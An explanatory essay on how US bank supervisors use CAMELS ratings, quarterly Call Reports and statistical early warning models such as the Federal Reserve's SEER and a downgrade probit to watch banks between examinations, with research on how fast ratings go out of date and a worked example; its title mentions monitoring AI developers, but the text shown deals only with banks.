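# Statistical Early Warning Models in Bank Supervision, and Whether AI Developers Could Be Monitored the Same Way

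## Bank examinations, ratings and the months between them

An early warning model is a statistical formula that uses the figures a bank reports each quarter to estimate how likely the bank is to get into trouble. American supervisors use such models alongside on-site examinations, in which examiners go through a bank's records, question its managers and grade its condition. Examinations are thorough, but a year or more usually passes between them, and the models cover the time in between. Whether a similar arrangement could work for the companies that train the most capable AI models depends a good deal on how well it has worked for banks.

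Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, along with the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most of the other state-chartered banks. State regulators carry out some examinations too.

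### What examiners grade

Examiners go on site because a bank's accounts leave a lot out. A balance sheet gives a bank's total business loans, but an examiner can open the file on a single loan and see whether anyone checked the borrower's income. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), the official text of the grading scheme, lists the things examiners weigh when they judge a bank's assets, including lending standards, gaps in loan paperwork and internal controls, none of which appears as a line in a financial statement.

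Examiners grade six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

- **Capital:** whether the owners' stake in the bank is large enough to absorb the losses its risks could produce.
- **Asset quality:** how likely borrowers are to repay the bank's loans and investments, and how well the bank tracks the ones going wrong.
- **Management:** how capable the directors and managers are of identifying, measuring and controlling the bank's risks.
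- **Earnings:** how large the profits are and how dependable. Profits that a bank keeps add to its capital.
- **Liquidity:** whether the bank can meet withdrawals and fund the loans it has promised, at a reasonable cost.
- **Sensitivity to market risk:** for most banks, how much a change in interest rates would hurt.

Examiners grade each of the six components from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They also give the whole bank a grade on the same scale, called the composite, which they set by judgment rather than by averaging the six. They may give one component more weight than another depending on the bank, and the rules direct them to give management special consideration. Two banks with the same component grades can therefore end up with different composites, so anyone using a formula to predict composites is trying to predict examiners' judgment.

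The agencies adopted the system in 1979 with five components and added a sixth, market risk, effective 1997. The FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies agree on common standards, kept the basic structure in the revision it finalized on 4 December 2026. Supervisors share the grades with a bank's directors and senior managers but not with the public.

### Why the line between 2 and 3 matters

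Supervisors regard banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2 as sound and banks with a 3, 4 or 5 as unsatisfactory. For early warning purposes, a downgrade is a fall from the first group to the second. A fall from 1 to 2 does not count, because supervisors still regard the bank as sound.

Under the official definitions, the supervisory response to a bank rated 2 is "informal and limited". A bank rated 3 needs more than normal supervision, which may include enforcement action, and its managers may be unable or unwilling to fix problems in time. It also no longer qualifies for the longer of the two examination cycles.

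Banks with worse grades are also more likely to fail. *Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?* (Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan, 2002) reports how many American banks held each grade in each year from 1993 to 1998 and how many of them failed. The table below adds up the yearly counts, so a bank that appears in all six years counts six times.

| Composite | Official description, in brief | Usual supervisory response | Failures, 1993–98 | Failure rate per year |
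|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | Routine | 1 in 20,331 | 0.005% |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, moderate weaknesses | Informal and limited | 4 in 36,119 | 0.01% |
| 3 | Some supervisory concern; failure unlikely | More than normal supervision, perhaps enforcement | 5 in 5,687 | 0.09% |
| 4 | Unsafe and unsound; failure a distinct possibility | Close attention, usually formal enforcement | 24 in 1,933 | 1.2% |
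| 5 | Extremely unsafe and unsound; failure highly probable | Ongoing attention; needs outside help at once | 24 in 475 | 5.1% |

A bank rated 3 was about eight times as likely to fail as a bank rated 2. That ratio is rough because it is based on five failures in one group and four in the other. Even among banks rated 3, fewer than one in a thousand failed in a year. The failure rate rises more between 3 and 4, so if supervisors cared only about imminent failure, they might sensibly set their threshold there.

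The case for drawing the line earlier is that failing banks tend to receive unsatisfactory grades while there is still time to act. Of the 58 banks that failed in those six years, 53 had held a 3, 4 or 5 at least a year beforehand. Gilbert and colleagues also cite earlier research on the failures of 1980 to 1994, a far worse period for banks, which found that only 74 percent of the failed banks held an unsatisfactory grade two years before failing. The rest were still rated satisfactory at that point.

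Only about one in twenty banks rated 5 failed within the year, although a 5 officially means that failure is "highly probable". The mid-1990s were good years for banking, and supervisors were presumably pressing these banks hard to find new capital or a buyer, so the low failure rate does not show that the rating was wrong. Any warning that people act on is hard to judge by its outcome, because the predicted event does not happen if the action works.

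Downgrades are much more common than failures, and their number varies widely with the economy. In the same research, 5,572 banks began 1990 with a rating of 2, and 690 of them, about one in eight, fell to a 3 or worse within the year. In 1995 the figure was 94 out of 4,885, or about one in fifty. Banks rated 1 rarely fell that far in a single year. In 1990, 38 of 2,182 did, and in 1995, 8 of 3,091.

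### Twelve months or eighteen

Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, most banks must have a full on-site examination every 12 months, and small banks in good condition every 18. The ceiling for the longer cycle rose from $1 billion in total assets to $3 billion in 2018, and doubled to $6 billion in September 2026.

The second change came from Congress, in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act. The three agencies put it into their regulations through an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comments but still allows them. Their joint announcement, *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (OCC, 2026), gives the new ceiling as $6 billion and calls the banks concerned "low-risk institutions". *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not* (Gayed, 2026) summarises the agencies' Federal Register notice, which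 estimates that 188 more banks and savings associations may qualify: 95 under the FDIC, 50 under the OCC and 43 under the Federal Reserve. That would raise the number eligible by about 5 percent, to 4,016. The rule took effect on 14 September 2026.

To qualify for the longer examination cycle, a bank must meet conditions besides the size limit. The OCC listed them when the size ceiling rose in 2018: a composite rating of 1 or 2, strong capital, no formal enforcement action in force and no change of control in the previous 12 months. Gayed reports that the 2026 rule keeps similar conditions and also requires a management component rating of 1 or 2. The agencies can still examine any bank sooner.

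Supervisors wait longest to re-examine the banks that did well in their last examination. This is a reasonable way to allocate examiners as long as the last rating still describes the bank, but ratings go out of date. An 18-month cycle gives a bank six more months than a 12-month cycle to change before examiners return.

The periodic visits described so far are what the FDIC calls point-in-time examinations. At very large banks, it generally uses continuous examination instead, in which dedicated staff review the bank throughout the year. The FDIC used to apply this process to nearly all the banks it supervises with $10 billion or more in assets. It has since raised the threshold to $30 billion, and banks in between now get a hybrid with fewer reviews and fewer dedicated examiners. The OCC's *Examinations* (2025), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, ended, from January 2026, mandatory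 examination work at community banks that is not required by statute or regulation. These changes leave supervisors relying more on off-site monitoring.

### The Call Report

Supervisors get most of their off-site information about a bank from its Call Report, which every bank with federal deposit insurance files at the end of each quarter. The report, formally called the Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income, contains a balance sheet, an income statement and a long series of supporting schedules. The FDIC (2026) lists three versions of the form, FFIEC 031, 041 and 051. Because all banks fill in standard forms, supervisors can compare thousands of banks line by line.

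The most useful lines for early warning cover loans that borrowers have stopped repaying on time. Banks report loans that are 30 to 89 days late, 90 days late or more, and in "nonaccrual" status. A bank normally counts the interest due on a loan as income, even when the borrower has fallen behind, until it moves the loan to nonaccrual. A loan that goes bad tends to move through these categories in turn, and successive quarterly reports can show this.

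The figures are always somewhat out of date by the time supervisors can use them. Under the FFIEC's (2026) instructions for the June 2026 report, banks have 30 days after the quarter ends to file, and banks with more than one foreign office generally have 35. At the Federal Reserve, as Gilbert and colleagues described it, analysts in Washington then run the new reports through the models each quarter and send the results to the 12 regional Reserve Banks. No rule sets how long these later steps take, but about 60 days after the quarter ends is a reasonable estimate of when supervisors have usable results.

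The lag behind events can be much longer than that. Suppose a borrower misses a payment due on 5 June and pays nothing afterwards. On 30 June the loan is only 25 days late, too few for the 30-to-89-day category. It first appears as late in the report for 30 September, when it is 117 days late and has skipped that category. The bank files this report by 30 October, almost five months after the missed payment. With another month for processing, the delay approaches half a year. This is still much quicker than waiting for the next examination if the last one has only just ended.

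### Watching from a distance

Off-site monitoring, which the agencies often call surveillance, means following a bank's condition from reported data without visiting it. The Federal Reserve's policy page *Surveillance* describes automated systems that search Call Reports and past examination data for banks that are deteriorating or taking on more risk, so that examiners can concentrate on the weak ones. Suppose examiners rate a bank 2 in January, and in April several property developers who borrowed from it stop paying. The next examination on an 18-month cycle is due in July of the following year, but the late payments appear in the report for 30 June, and supervisors could be asking about them by the end of August.

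Supervisors search the data in two main ways, with screens and with statistical models. A screen is a warning threshold on one or a few ratios, chosen by people who know banking. For instance, they might look at every bank whose late loans exceed a certain share of its assets. A statistical model is a weighted combination of ratios. To find the weights, analysts take data on many banks from past years, record which ones later failed or were downgraded, and use a computer to calculate the weights that best separate those banks from the rest. They then apply the weights to the latest Call Reports to get a single number for each bank, such as the probability of a downgrade within two years.

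Gilbert and colleagues report that models had outperformed screens in earlier comparisons. They still saw a place for screens, because supervisors can add one as soon as they start to worry about a new kind of lending. A model can account for the new risk only after enough banks have got into trouble from it to supply the data, and after analysts have tested the revised version.

Either method can produce a flag, a signal that someone should review a bank before its next scheduled examination. A flag does not change the bank's composite rating, and it may be a false alarm, since a ratio can move for harmless reasons. Off-site monitoring also helps supervisors plan scheduled examinations. If the reports suggest that a bank is heavily exposed to changes in interest rates, supervisors can add an interest-rate specialist to the examination team.

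Flagging banks rated 3, 4 or 5 would add little, because supervisors already watch them constantly. They watch sound banks, those rated 1 or 2, less closely, and these made up nearly 94 percent of all American banks in March 2000. Only 102 of the 7,976 banks in the St. Louis data that began 1995 with a 1 or a 2 were downgraded within the year, compared with 728 of 7,754 in 1990, at the start of a much harder period. Examiners cannot return early to thousands of banks to find a hundred that are deteriorating, so supervisors want a model that can identify which banks rated 1 or 2 need attention before the next visit.

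## How fast an examination rating goes out of date

Examination ratings become less accurate over time as banks change, a process called information decay. If ratings stayed accurate for two years, supervisors would gain little by monitoring Call Reports between examinations.

Nobody can observe a bank's true condition directly, so economists measure how fast ratings go out of date by comparing ratings of different ages with later outcomes, either a failure or the rating from the next examination. Even a new rating is wrong about some banks, so they also need a benchmark, usually a statistical forecast from the latest Call Report figures.

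### Old ratings against a failure forecast

*A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995), by two Federal Reserve economists, tests how well examination ratings predicted the bank failures of the late 1980s, when many banks had gone several years without an examination. It uses the ratings on file at the end of 1987 for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990.

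Cole and Gunther's benchmark forecast used seven Call Report figures, each as a share of the bank's assets. Higher owners' equity, net income and investment securities lowered the estimated probability of failure. More loans at least 90 days late, nonaccrual loans, foreclosed property and large certificates of deposit (funding that can leave quickly) raised it. Cole and Gunther calculated the weights from figures for the end of 1985 and the failures between April 1986 and March 1988. They then tested the model out of sample, meaning on later data than those used to fit it, by applying the weights to figures for the end of 1987.

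They ranked the banks from worst to best, once by forecast and once by rating. The composite rating has only five grades, so they broke ties with the average of the component grades. They then counted how many of the failures fell in the worst tenth of each ranking. A tenth picked at random would contain about 10 percent of the failures.

| Date of the figures behind the rating | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by rating | Failures in the worst tenth by forecast |
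|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

The first five rows are cumulative, each adding older ratings to those in the row above, so the table understates how badly the older ratings did. For banks with ratings from the first half of 1987 alone, Cole and Gunther report gaps about as large as the one in the bottom row. The forecast did about equally well in all five cumulative rows, which suggests that the banks with older ratings were not simply harder to predict.

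The worst tenth of the full sample is 988 banks. Ranking by examination rating put about 181 of the 244 failures in that group, and ranking by forecast put about 215 there. Under either ranking, more than three-quarters of the 988 survived.

Cole and Gunther conclude that once a rating is more than two quarters old, the forecast usually predicts survival better. In the journal version, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), they likewise find that ratings start to become noticeably less reliable in the second or third quarter after the examination.

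The test is a little unfair to ratings, which examiners never meant as forecasts of failure. It also makes the forecast look better than it should for recently examined banks, because examiners make banks write off bad loans and the corrected figures go into the Call Report. A forecast made soon afterwards therefore already includes some of what the examiners found. Cole and Gunther got similar results for other two-year windows between 1988 and 1992. After that, too few banks failed for a meaningful test.

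### What an old rating still adds

*Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999) examines how long an old rating remains useful to someone who also has the current Call Report. It divides what examiners learn into public information, which supervisors can update every quarter from the bank's filings, and private information, such as an opinion of the bank's internal controls, which they can update only by examining the bank again. How quickly the private information goes out of date should determine how often examiners visit.

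The data cover 49,455 full examinations between 1989 and 1995 and match each new rating with the bank's previous rating and its Call Report for the quarter before. Of the 8,324 examinations in 1992, 2,419 came more than three years after the bank's last one, probably because the agencies were catching up after a 1991 act of Congress required annual examinations.

Hirtle and Lopez then built two models of the new rating. The off-site model used Call Report figures, along with a few facts such as the bank's region, to give a probability for each of the five grades. The examination model used all of that plus the previous rating, with a separate weight for each of fifteen age bands. They fitted both models on one year's examinations and forecast the next year's, scoring the forecasts with this formula:

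score = −(1/N) × Σ log(pₙ)

Here N is the number of banks and pₙ is the probability the model gave to the grade bank n received. Lower scores are better. Suppose examiners rate a bank 2. A model that gave that grade a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69, and one that gave it 60 percent scores 0.51, an improvement of 0.18. When the previous rating was four quarters old, adding it to the model improved the average score by between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on the year.

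The previous rating stopped improving the forecasts once it was between 6 and 12 quarters old. *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez 1999) puts the limit at 6 to 7 quarters for the 1990 and 1991 forecasts, when the banking industry was in trouble, and at 10 to 12 quarters after that. For banks previously rated 3, 4 or 5, the limit was 3 to 6 quarters in both good and bad years. Ratings more than three years old generally made the forecasts worse.

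Hirtle and Lopez also counted how often each model's expected grade, rounded to a whole number, was right. In the 1990 data, the off-site model was right for about 67 percent of banks and the examination model for about 75 percent when the previous rating was no more than six quarters old. When the previous rating was older, both models were right for about 40 percent.

Supervisors choose when to examine, which could bias these results. If they return sooner to banks they suspect have changed, the banks left with old ratings will be unusually stable, and ratings will seem to stay accurate for longer than they do. Hirtle and Lopez checked for this in two ways. They found that ratings changed more often after longer gaps between examinations, which would not happen if supervisors always timed their visits to the changes. They also replaced the actual gap with one estimated from changes in the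 bank's accounts, and the limits stayed almost the same.

A rating adds nothing once it is 6 to 12 quarters old, so Hirtle and Lopez call this limit an upper bound and think examiners should return sooner. The 18-month examination cycle is six quarters long, so in a bad year for banking, a rating given at the start of the cycle would have little left to add by the end.

### Why two quarters and twelve quarters can both be right

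Cole and Gunther compared how well the old rating and the forecast each predicted failure on its own. Hirtle and Lopez tested whether adding the old rating to Call Report data improved predictions of the bank's next rating. An old rating can predict failure less accurately than the forecast and still add information to the Call Report that helps predict the next rating.

Suppose examiners rate a bank 2 and note that its directors rarely question the chief executive's lending. A year later, the latest Call Report would be a better guide than the old rating to whether the bank will survive. But the directors probably still rarely question the lending, and the Call Report would not show that. Using both sources could therefore give a better prediction of the next rating than using the Call Report alone.

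The outcomes differ too. Failure depends heavily on losses and capital, which banks report every quarter, while a composite rating also reflects management, which may change slowly. For that reason alone, I expect old ratings to stay more useful for predicting later composite ratings than for predicting failure.

 

The outcome Hirtle and Lopez use, a bank's next rating, also has a weakness because it is an examiner's opinion. An examiner who has read the last report may hesitate to depart from it, so the old rating could help predict the new one even if the bank had changed. Their test cannot separate this hesitation from real information about the bank.

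### Predicting failure one year ahead and five

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, uses confidential ratings from 2000 to 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in the data failed. In the last year before failure, 70 percent of the ratings on file were a 5 and only 7 percent were a 1 or a 2. Silicon Valley Bank, which held a 2 before it failed in March 2023, was a rare exception.

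Correia and colleagues use the AUC to compare ratings with a forecast based on income, funding and loan growth. The AUC is the probability that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bank that later failed than to a randomly chosen bank that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the out-of-sample results.

| When the bank failed | Rating alone | Financial figures alone | Both |
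|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Ratings did slightly better than the figures at one year and clearly worse after that. The one-year result is probably consistent with Cole and Gunther's, even though Correia and colleagues also carried each rating forward until an examination changed it. In the last year before failure, supervisors examine banks often, on average 177 days after the previous examination, so most of the ratings that mattered were probably less than two quarters old. Cole and Gunther found that ratings of that age did as well as the forecast.

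Combining ratings with financial figures helps predict failures within a year, but the AUC hardly reflects this because it is an insensitive measure when failures are so rare. Suppose supervisors flag the riskiest banks first and stop once they have caught a tenth of the failures due within a year. If they used ratings alone, about 28 percent of the flagged banks would have failed. The share would be about 30 percent with the financial figures alone and about 50 percent with both.

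How much credit supervisors deserve for the one-year result is open to dispute. In the conference slides *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Tomy (2026) suggests that supervisors may give a 5 only once outsiders can see that the bank will fail. Tomy calls one-year prediction "a low bar" because simple accounting formulas have long predicted corporate bankruptcy that far ahead. The result is also somewhat circular, since supervisors influence both the rating and the outcome. The July 2026 revision of *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025) emphasises that failures typically follow a supervisor's decision to close the bank.

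The ratings are harder to defend over longer horizons. In the five years before banks failed, 52 percent of their ratings on file were still a 1 or a 2. The banks with the fastest loan growth were the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. Correia and colleagues offer two explanations: supervisors may overlook the risks of a boom, or the political and economic consequences may deter them from restraining a bank that still looks healthy. In February 2026 slides with the same title, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive".

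### Why examiners still have to visit

On an 18-month examination cycle, a bank's rating is more than two quarters old at least two-thirds of the time. That is a strong case for monitoring banks between examinations. Replacing examinations with forecasts would be a mistake, because the forecasts partly depend on the examinations.

Banks have some freedom to decide when to admit that a loan has gone bad, and examiners limit that freedom. Correia and colleagues found that banks become much more likely to revise their reported income or capital in the month of an examination and just after it. In failing banks, revisions following examinations can account for up to half of the fall in capital over their last five years. They warn that financial figures might predict failure less well if supervisors checked them less.

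One of their own results seems to be evidence against this. When they left the revisions out of the data, the one-year AUC of a forecast from income and funding fell only from 0.933 to 0.929. But the banks that filed those unrevised reports knew that examiners were coming, so we can't tell from this result how they would have reported if no examiners had been coming.

It is harder to say how much examiners learn only by going on site. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of companies that own banks, which are rated separately from the banks themselves. Previous ratings, financial figures and market data explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in the new ratings. On average, on-site ratings differed from the prediction by 0.027 of a grade more than off-site ratings did. This small difference came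 mainly from privately held companies, about which the public knows less. Tomy objects that the unexplained variation also includes random noise and the effect of anything the model left out. The average could also hide a few visits on which examiners found something serious.

Cole and Gunther thought that examiners were more likely than a model to notice a new kind of problem that had not yet appeared in the accounts. Models also need outcomes to learn from. Hirtle and Lopez could fit their off-site model only because examiners had visited thousands of banks and graded them. Without new visits, there would be no new grades to update the model or check whether it still worked.

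## Predicting failure, a rating or a downgrade: the Federal Reserve's models

Before analysts fit an early warning model, they have to choose which outcome it should predict. Economists at the Federal Reserve have built separate models to predict whether a bank will fail, whether examiners would give it a poor rating if they visited today, and whether examiners will soon downgrade it. Each model needs its own outcome label, a record of what happened to each bank in the past data.

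The three outcomes often apply to different banks. A bank rated 4 that has almost run out of capital may well fail, but examiners cannot downgrade it in the sense used here because they already consider it unsatisfactory. A bank with ample capital and poor managers may hold a 3 for years without coming close to failure. A bank rated 2 whose borrowers have just begun to pay late might keep its rating in an examination tomorrow but lose it in one next year. A model fitted to failures would identify the bank that is short of capital, which supervisors are already watching. A model fitted to downgrades seems better for finding the bank whose borrowers are paying late.

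Failures provide far fewer labels than downgrades or ratings. Gilbert and colleagues count 848 downgrades of sound banks from 1993 to 1998, a period with 58 bank failures. Ratings are the most plentiful, since every full examination produces one. But examiners record ratings and downgrades only when they visit. If a bank deteriorates and recovers between two visits, it will appear in the data as having stayed sound.

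A label also needs a time limit. The FDIC's *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter in its history of the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s, compares banks that failed in 1986 or 1987 with banks that survived. In 1982 the two groups looked much alike. Equity averaged 8.3 percent of assets at the banks that later failed and 8.8 percent at the survivors, while problem loans averaged 2.3 percent and 1.4 percent, respectively. Just before the failures, the failing banks' equity had fallen to 1.5 percent of assets and their problem loans exceeded 12 percent. Such ratios identify banks already in distress much better than banks that will be in distress years later, so a horizon of about two years is a sensible compromise.

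### From ranked ratios to fitted weights

Until 1993 the Federal Reserve relied mainly on its Uniform Bank Surveillance Screen, which dated from the mid-1980s. The screen sorted banks into nine groups by size, with a tenth for new banks. Within each group it ranked banks on capital, net income, liquid assets, and late and nonaccrual loans, each as a share of assets. Analysts added up the four ranks, giving each the same weight, and looked more closely at the banks with the worst totals.

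*FIMS: A New Monitoring System for Banking Institutions* (Federal Reserve, 1995), by Cole, Gunther and their colleague Barbara Cornyn, described the flaws in this method. Nobody had tested statistically whether these were the best ratios to use, or whether capital deserved the same weight as late loans. The weights also stayed the same when conditions changed. Because banks were ranked within size groups, their ranks would not move if every bank in a group got worse together, and a bank's rank could change when it grew into the next group even though its condition had not changed.

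The replacement, the Financial Institutions Monitoring System (FIMS), used weights derived from data on past banks. It was the forerunner of the System to Estimate Examination Ratings (SEER), a pair of models that the Federal Reserve used from 1994 until 2005.

### Probit and logit

One of SEER's models is a probit and the other is a type of logit. Both methods begin by multiplying each of a bank's figures by a weight and adding up the results:

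z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the bank's figures, such as late loans as a percentage of assets, and the b's are the weights, which statisticians call coefficients. The constant b₀, the intercept, is the same for every bank. The total, z, can be any number, positive or negative, so it cannot serve as a probability. A probit converts it into one with the bell curve:

p = Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, −1 gives 16 percent, −2 gives about 2 percent, and +1 gives 84 percent. The score can be thought of as the part of a bank's risk that shows in its figures, to which luck and everything else outside the figures add a random amount. The event happens if the total is above zero, so a bank with a score of −2 would need an unusually large random amount.

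A logit uses a different curve with a similar S shape:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitted to the same data, the two methods usually give similar probabilities, though their weights are on different scales.

A computer finds the weights by searching for the set that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. Good weights give a high probability of failure to banks that failed and a low one to banks that survived. This is the same as minimising the logarithmic score that Hirtle and Lopez used to compare their forecasts.

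A multinomial logit extends the method to more than two outcomes. For ratings, it calculates a score for each of the five grades and converts the scores into five probabilities that add up to 1:

P(grade k) = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄) + e^(z₅))

Suppose a bank's scores for grades 1 to 5 are 0, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The probabilities are then about 9, 64, 23, 3 and 1 percent. One way to reduce these to a single number is to multiply each grade by its probability and add the results. This gives about 2.2, so the bank looks like a slightly weak 2.

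### SEER's two models

SEER's risk rank model is a probit model of bank failure. It counts as failures both banks that fail within 24 months and banks whose tangible capital (roughly, the owners' stake minus assets that are hard to sell, such as goodwill) drops below 2 percent of total assets. Including these nearly insolvent banks makes sense because a bank that needed a last-minute rescue by a buyer was not healthy, and it also provides more cases for fitting the model.

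Failures became so rare after the early 1990s that the Federal Reserve could not usefully refit its model for predicting them. When Gilbert and colleagues described the model in 2002, its weights still came from data ending in 1991. An advantage of fixed weights is that any rise in the estimated probabilities from one year to the next must come from changes in the banks' figures. But the weights reflect how banks failed in the 1980s and may not suit later failures.

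SEER's rating model is a multinomial logit. It uses a bank's latest quarterly figures and its previous rating to estimate the composite rating that examiners would give if they visited now. Gilbert and colleagues call this estimate a "shadow" rating. If a bank's official rating is a 2 and its shadow rating is close to 3, the official rating is probably out of date. Examiners issue new ratings all the time, so analysts could refit the model every quarter to pick up changes in what was getting banks into trouble or in how strictly examiners were grading.

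Analysts fitted both models to all commercial banks, including those already in poor condition, so neither was designed specifically to find the banks supervisors most wanted to find. Supervisors could still rank only the sound banks by probability of failure or by shadow rating, but the models had not been fitted for that purpose.

### A model for sound banks only

Gilbert and colleagues therefore built an experimental model to predict downgrades directly. It is a probit model fitted only to banks rated 1 or 2. The label is 1 if examiners lowered the bank's rating to 3, 4 or 5 at any time in the following two calendar years, and 0 if they examined the bank in that period and left its rating at 1 or 2.

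| | SEER risk rank model | SEER rating model | Experimental downgrade model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Failure, or tangible capital below 2% of assets | Composite rating, 1 to 5 | Fall from 1 or 2 to 3, 4 or 5 |
| Period covered | Next 24 months | Now | Next 24 months |
| Banks used to fit it | All commercial banks | All commercial banks | Banks rated 1 or 2 |
| Method | Probit | Multinomial logit | Probit |
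| Refitting | None after the 1991 data | Every quarter | Every year |
| Result for each bank | Probability of failure | Shadow rating | Probability of a downgrade |

They fitted the model six times. The earliest version matched year-end 1989 figures with downgrades in 1990 and 1991, and the latest matched year-end 1994 figures with downgrades in 1995 and 1996. Each version used between 8,361 and 9,200 banks. They left out banks less than five years old because new banks often lose money at first without being in danger, and their unusual ratios would have distorted the weights.

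The weights are slow to update because the label covers two years of downgrades. Supervisors could not have calculated the 1990–91 weights until the end of 1991, when they would have applied them to new figures to predict downgrades in 1992 and 1993. The accounts used to calculate the weights would have been two years old by then, and three years old by the time the next version was ready. A rating model does not have this delay because it needs only the latest round of examinations.

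The downgrade model has 13 inputs. The first ten in the table are percentages of the bank's total assets.

| Input | Expected effect on downgrade risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (equity minus goodwill) | Lowers it | Absorbs losses |
| Net income | Lowers it | Adds to capital and cushions shocks |
| Loans 30–89 days late | Raises it | Banks write off more of these than of loans paid on time |
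| Loans 90 or more days late | Raises it | Same |
| Nonaccrual loans | Raises it | Same |
| Foreclosed property | Raises it | Many loans have gone bad, or the bank cannot sell what it seized |
| Commercial and industrial loans | Raises it | Losses on them have been high historically |
| Home loans | Lowers it | Losses on them have been low historically |
| Investment securities | Lowers it | The bank can sell them to meet withdrawals |
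| Large certificates of deposit | Raises it | Holders may leave for a better interest rate |
| Size (natural logarithm of assets) | Unclear | Large banks can spread their risks, but may then take more of them |
| Composite rating of 2 (instead of 1) | Raises it | Banks rated 2 fall to a 3 or worse more often |
| Management grade worse than the composite | Raises it | Examiners have seen problems that have not yet affected the accounts |

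The first 11 inputs also appear in SEER's risk rank model. Most of the loan measures record loans that have already gone wrong, so Gilbert and colleagues added the shares of commercial and home loans to provide some information about future losses.

The last two inputs come from examiners. The management input is 1 if a bank's management grade is worse than its composite grade (for example, a 3 for management at a bank rated 2 overall) and 0 otherwise. Both inputs can be up to 18 months old, or older if an examination is late, and the model gives an old grade the same weight as a new one.

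Eight inputs had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in all six versions: capital, net income, the three measures of late and nonaccrual loans, large certificates of deposit, and the two inputs from examiners. Other things being equal, larger banks were more likely to be downgraded in the 1990–91 version but less likely in every later one.

Downgrades are harder to predict than failures, because a bank on the borderline between a 2 and a 3 looks much less unusual than one about to close. On an approximate measure of fit, the 13 inputs explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation in downgrades. The corresponding figure for the risk rank model was 63 percent.

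### One bank, worked through

The table below applies the published weights for 1990–91 to an invented bank, first in good condition and then in trouble. The bank has a composite rating of 2 and $100 million in assets. The model uses assets in thousands of dollars, so the size input is the natural logarithm of 100,000, or 11.513. Five inputs change when the bank is in trouble: it has more late loans in both categories, more nonaccrual loans, no profit and a weak management grade.

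| Input | Weight | Good condition | Weight × input | In trouble | Weight × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.053 | – | −2.053 | – | −2.053 |
| Capital | −0.053 | 9% | −0.477 | 9% | −0.477 |
| Net income | −0.242 | 1% | −0.242 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Loans 30–89 days late | 0.100 | 0.8% | 0.080 | 2.0% | 0.200 |
| Loans 90+ days late | 0.396 | 0.2% | 0.079 | 1.2% | 0.475 |
| Nonaccrual loans | 0.227 | 0.4% | 0.091 | 2.0% | 0.454 |
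| Foreclosed property | 0.212 | 0.3% | 0.064 | 0.3% | 0.064 |
| Commercial loans | 0.010 | 10% | 0.100 | 10% | 0.100 |
| Home loans | −0.005 | 15% | −0.075 | 15% | −0.075 |
| Securities | −0.015 | 25% | −0.375 | 25% | −0.375 |
| Large certificates of deposit | 0.017 | 8% | 0.136 | 8% | 0.136 |
| Size | 0.076 | 11.513 | 0.875 | 11.513 | 0.875 |
| Composite rating of 2 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.622 |
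| Weak management grade | 0.488 | 0 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.488 |
| **Score (z)** | | | **−1.175** | | **0.434** |
| **Probability, Φ(z)** | | | **12%** | | **67%** |

The bank has about a 12 percent chance of a downgrade within two years when it is in good condition, and about a two in three chance when it is in trouble. A 12 percent chance over two years was better than average for the time, since about one in eight banks rated 2 fell that far in each of the two years.

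Because the score is a sum, supervisors can trace the increase to its causes. The extra late and nonaccrual loans add 0.879 to the score, which raises the probability from 12 to 38 percent. The loss of all profit adds 0.242, which raises the probability to 48 percent. The weak management grade adds 0.488, which raises it to 67 percent.

A given change in an input always changes the score by the same amount, but its effect on the probability depends on the bank's other figures. In the troubled bank, the weak management grade raises the probability by 19 percentage points. If that grade were the bank's only problem, it would raise the probability by 13 points, from 12 to 25 percent. A new problem changes the probability most at banks already near 50 percent, where the curve is steepest.

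Examiners' opinions matter a good deal in this model, even though it runs off site. The weak management grade raises the score by slightly more than the bank's entire capital lowers it. If the healthy bank had held a 1 instead of a 2, with identical accounts, its probability would have been under 4 percent.

Oddly, loans 90 days late also carry more weight than nonaccrual loans, which are usually in worse shape. This may be because a bank with nonaccrual loans has begun to report its losses, while a bank that still counts interest on loans three months overdue may still have most of its losses left to report.

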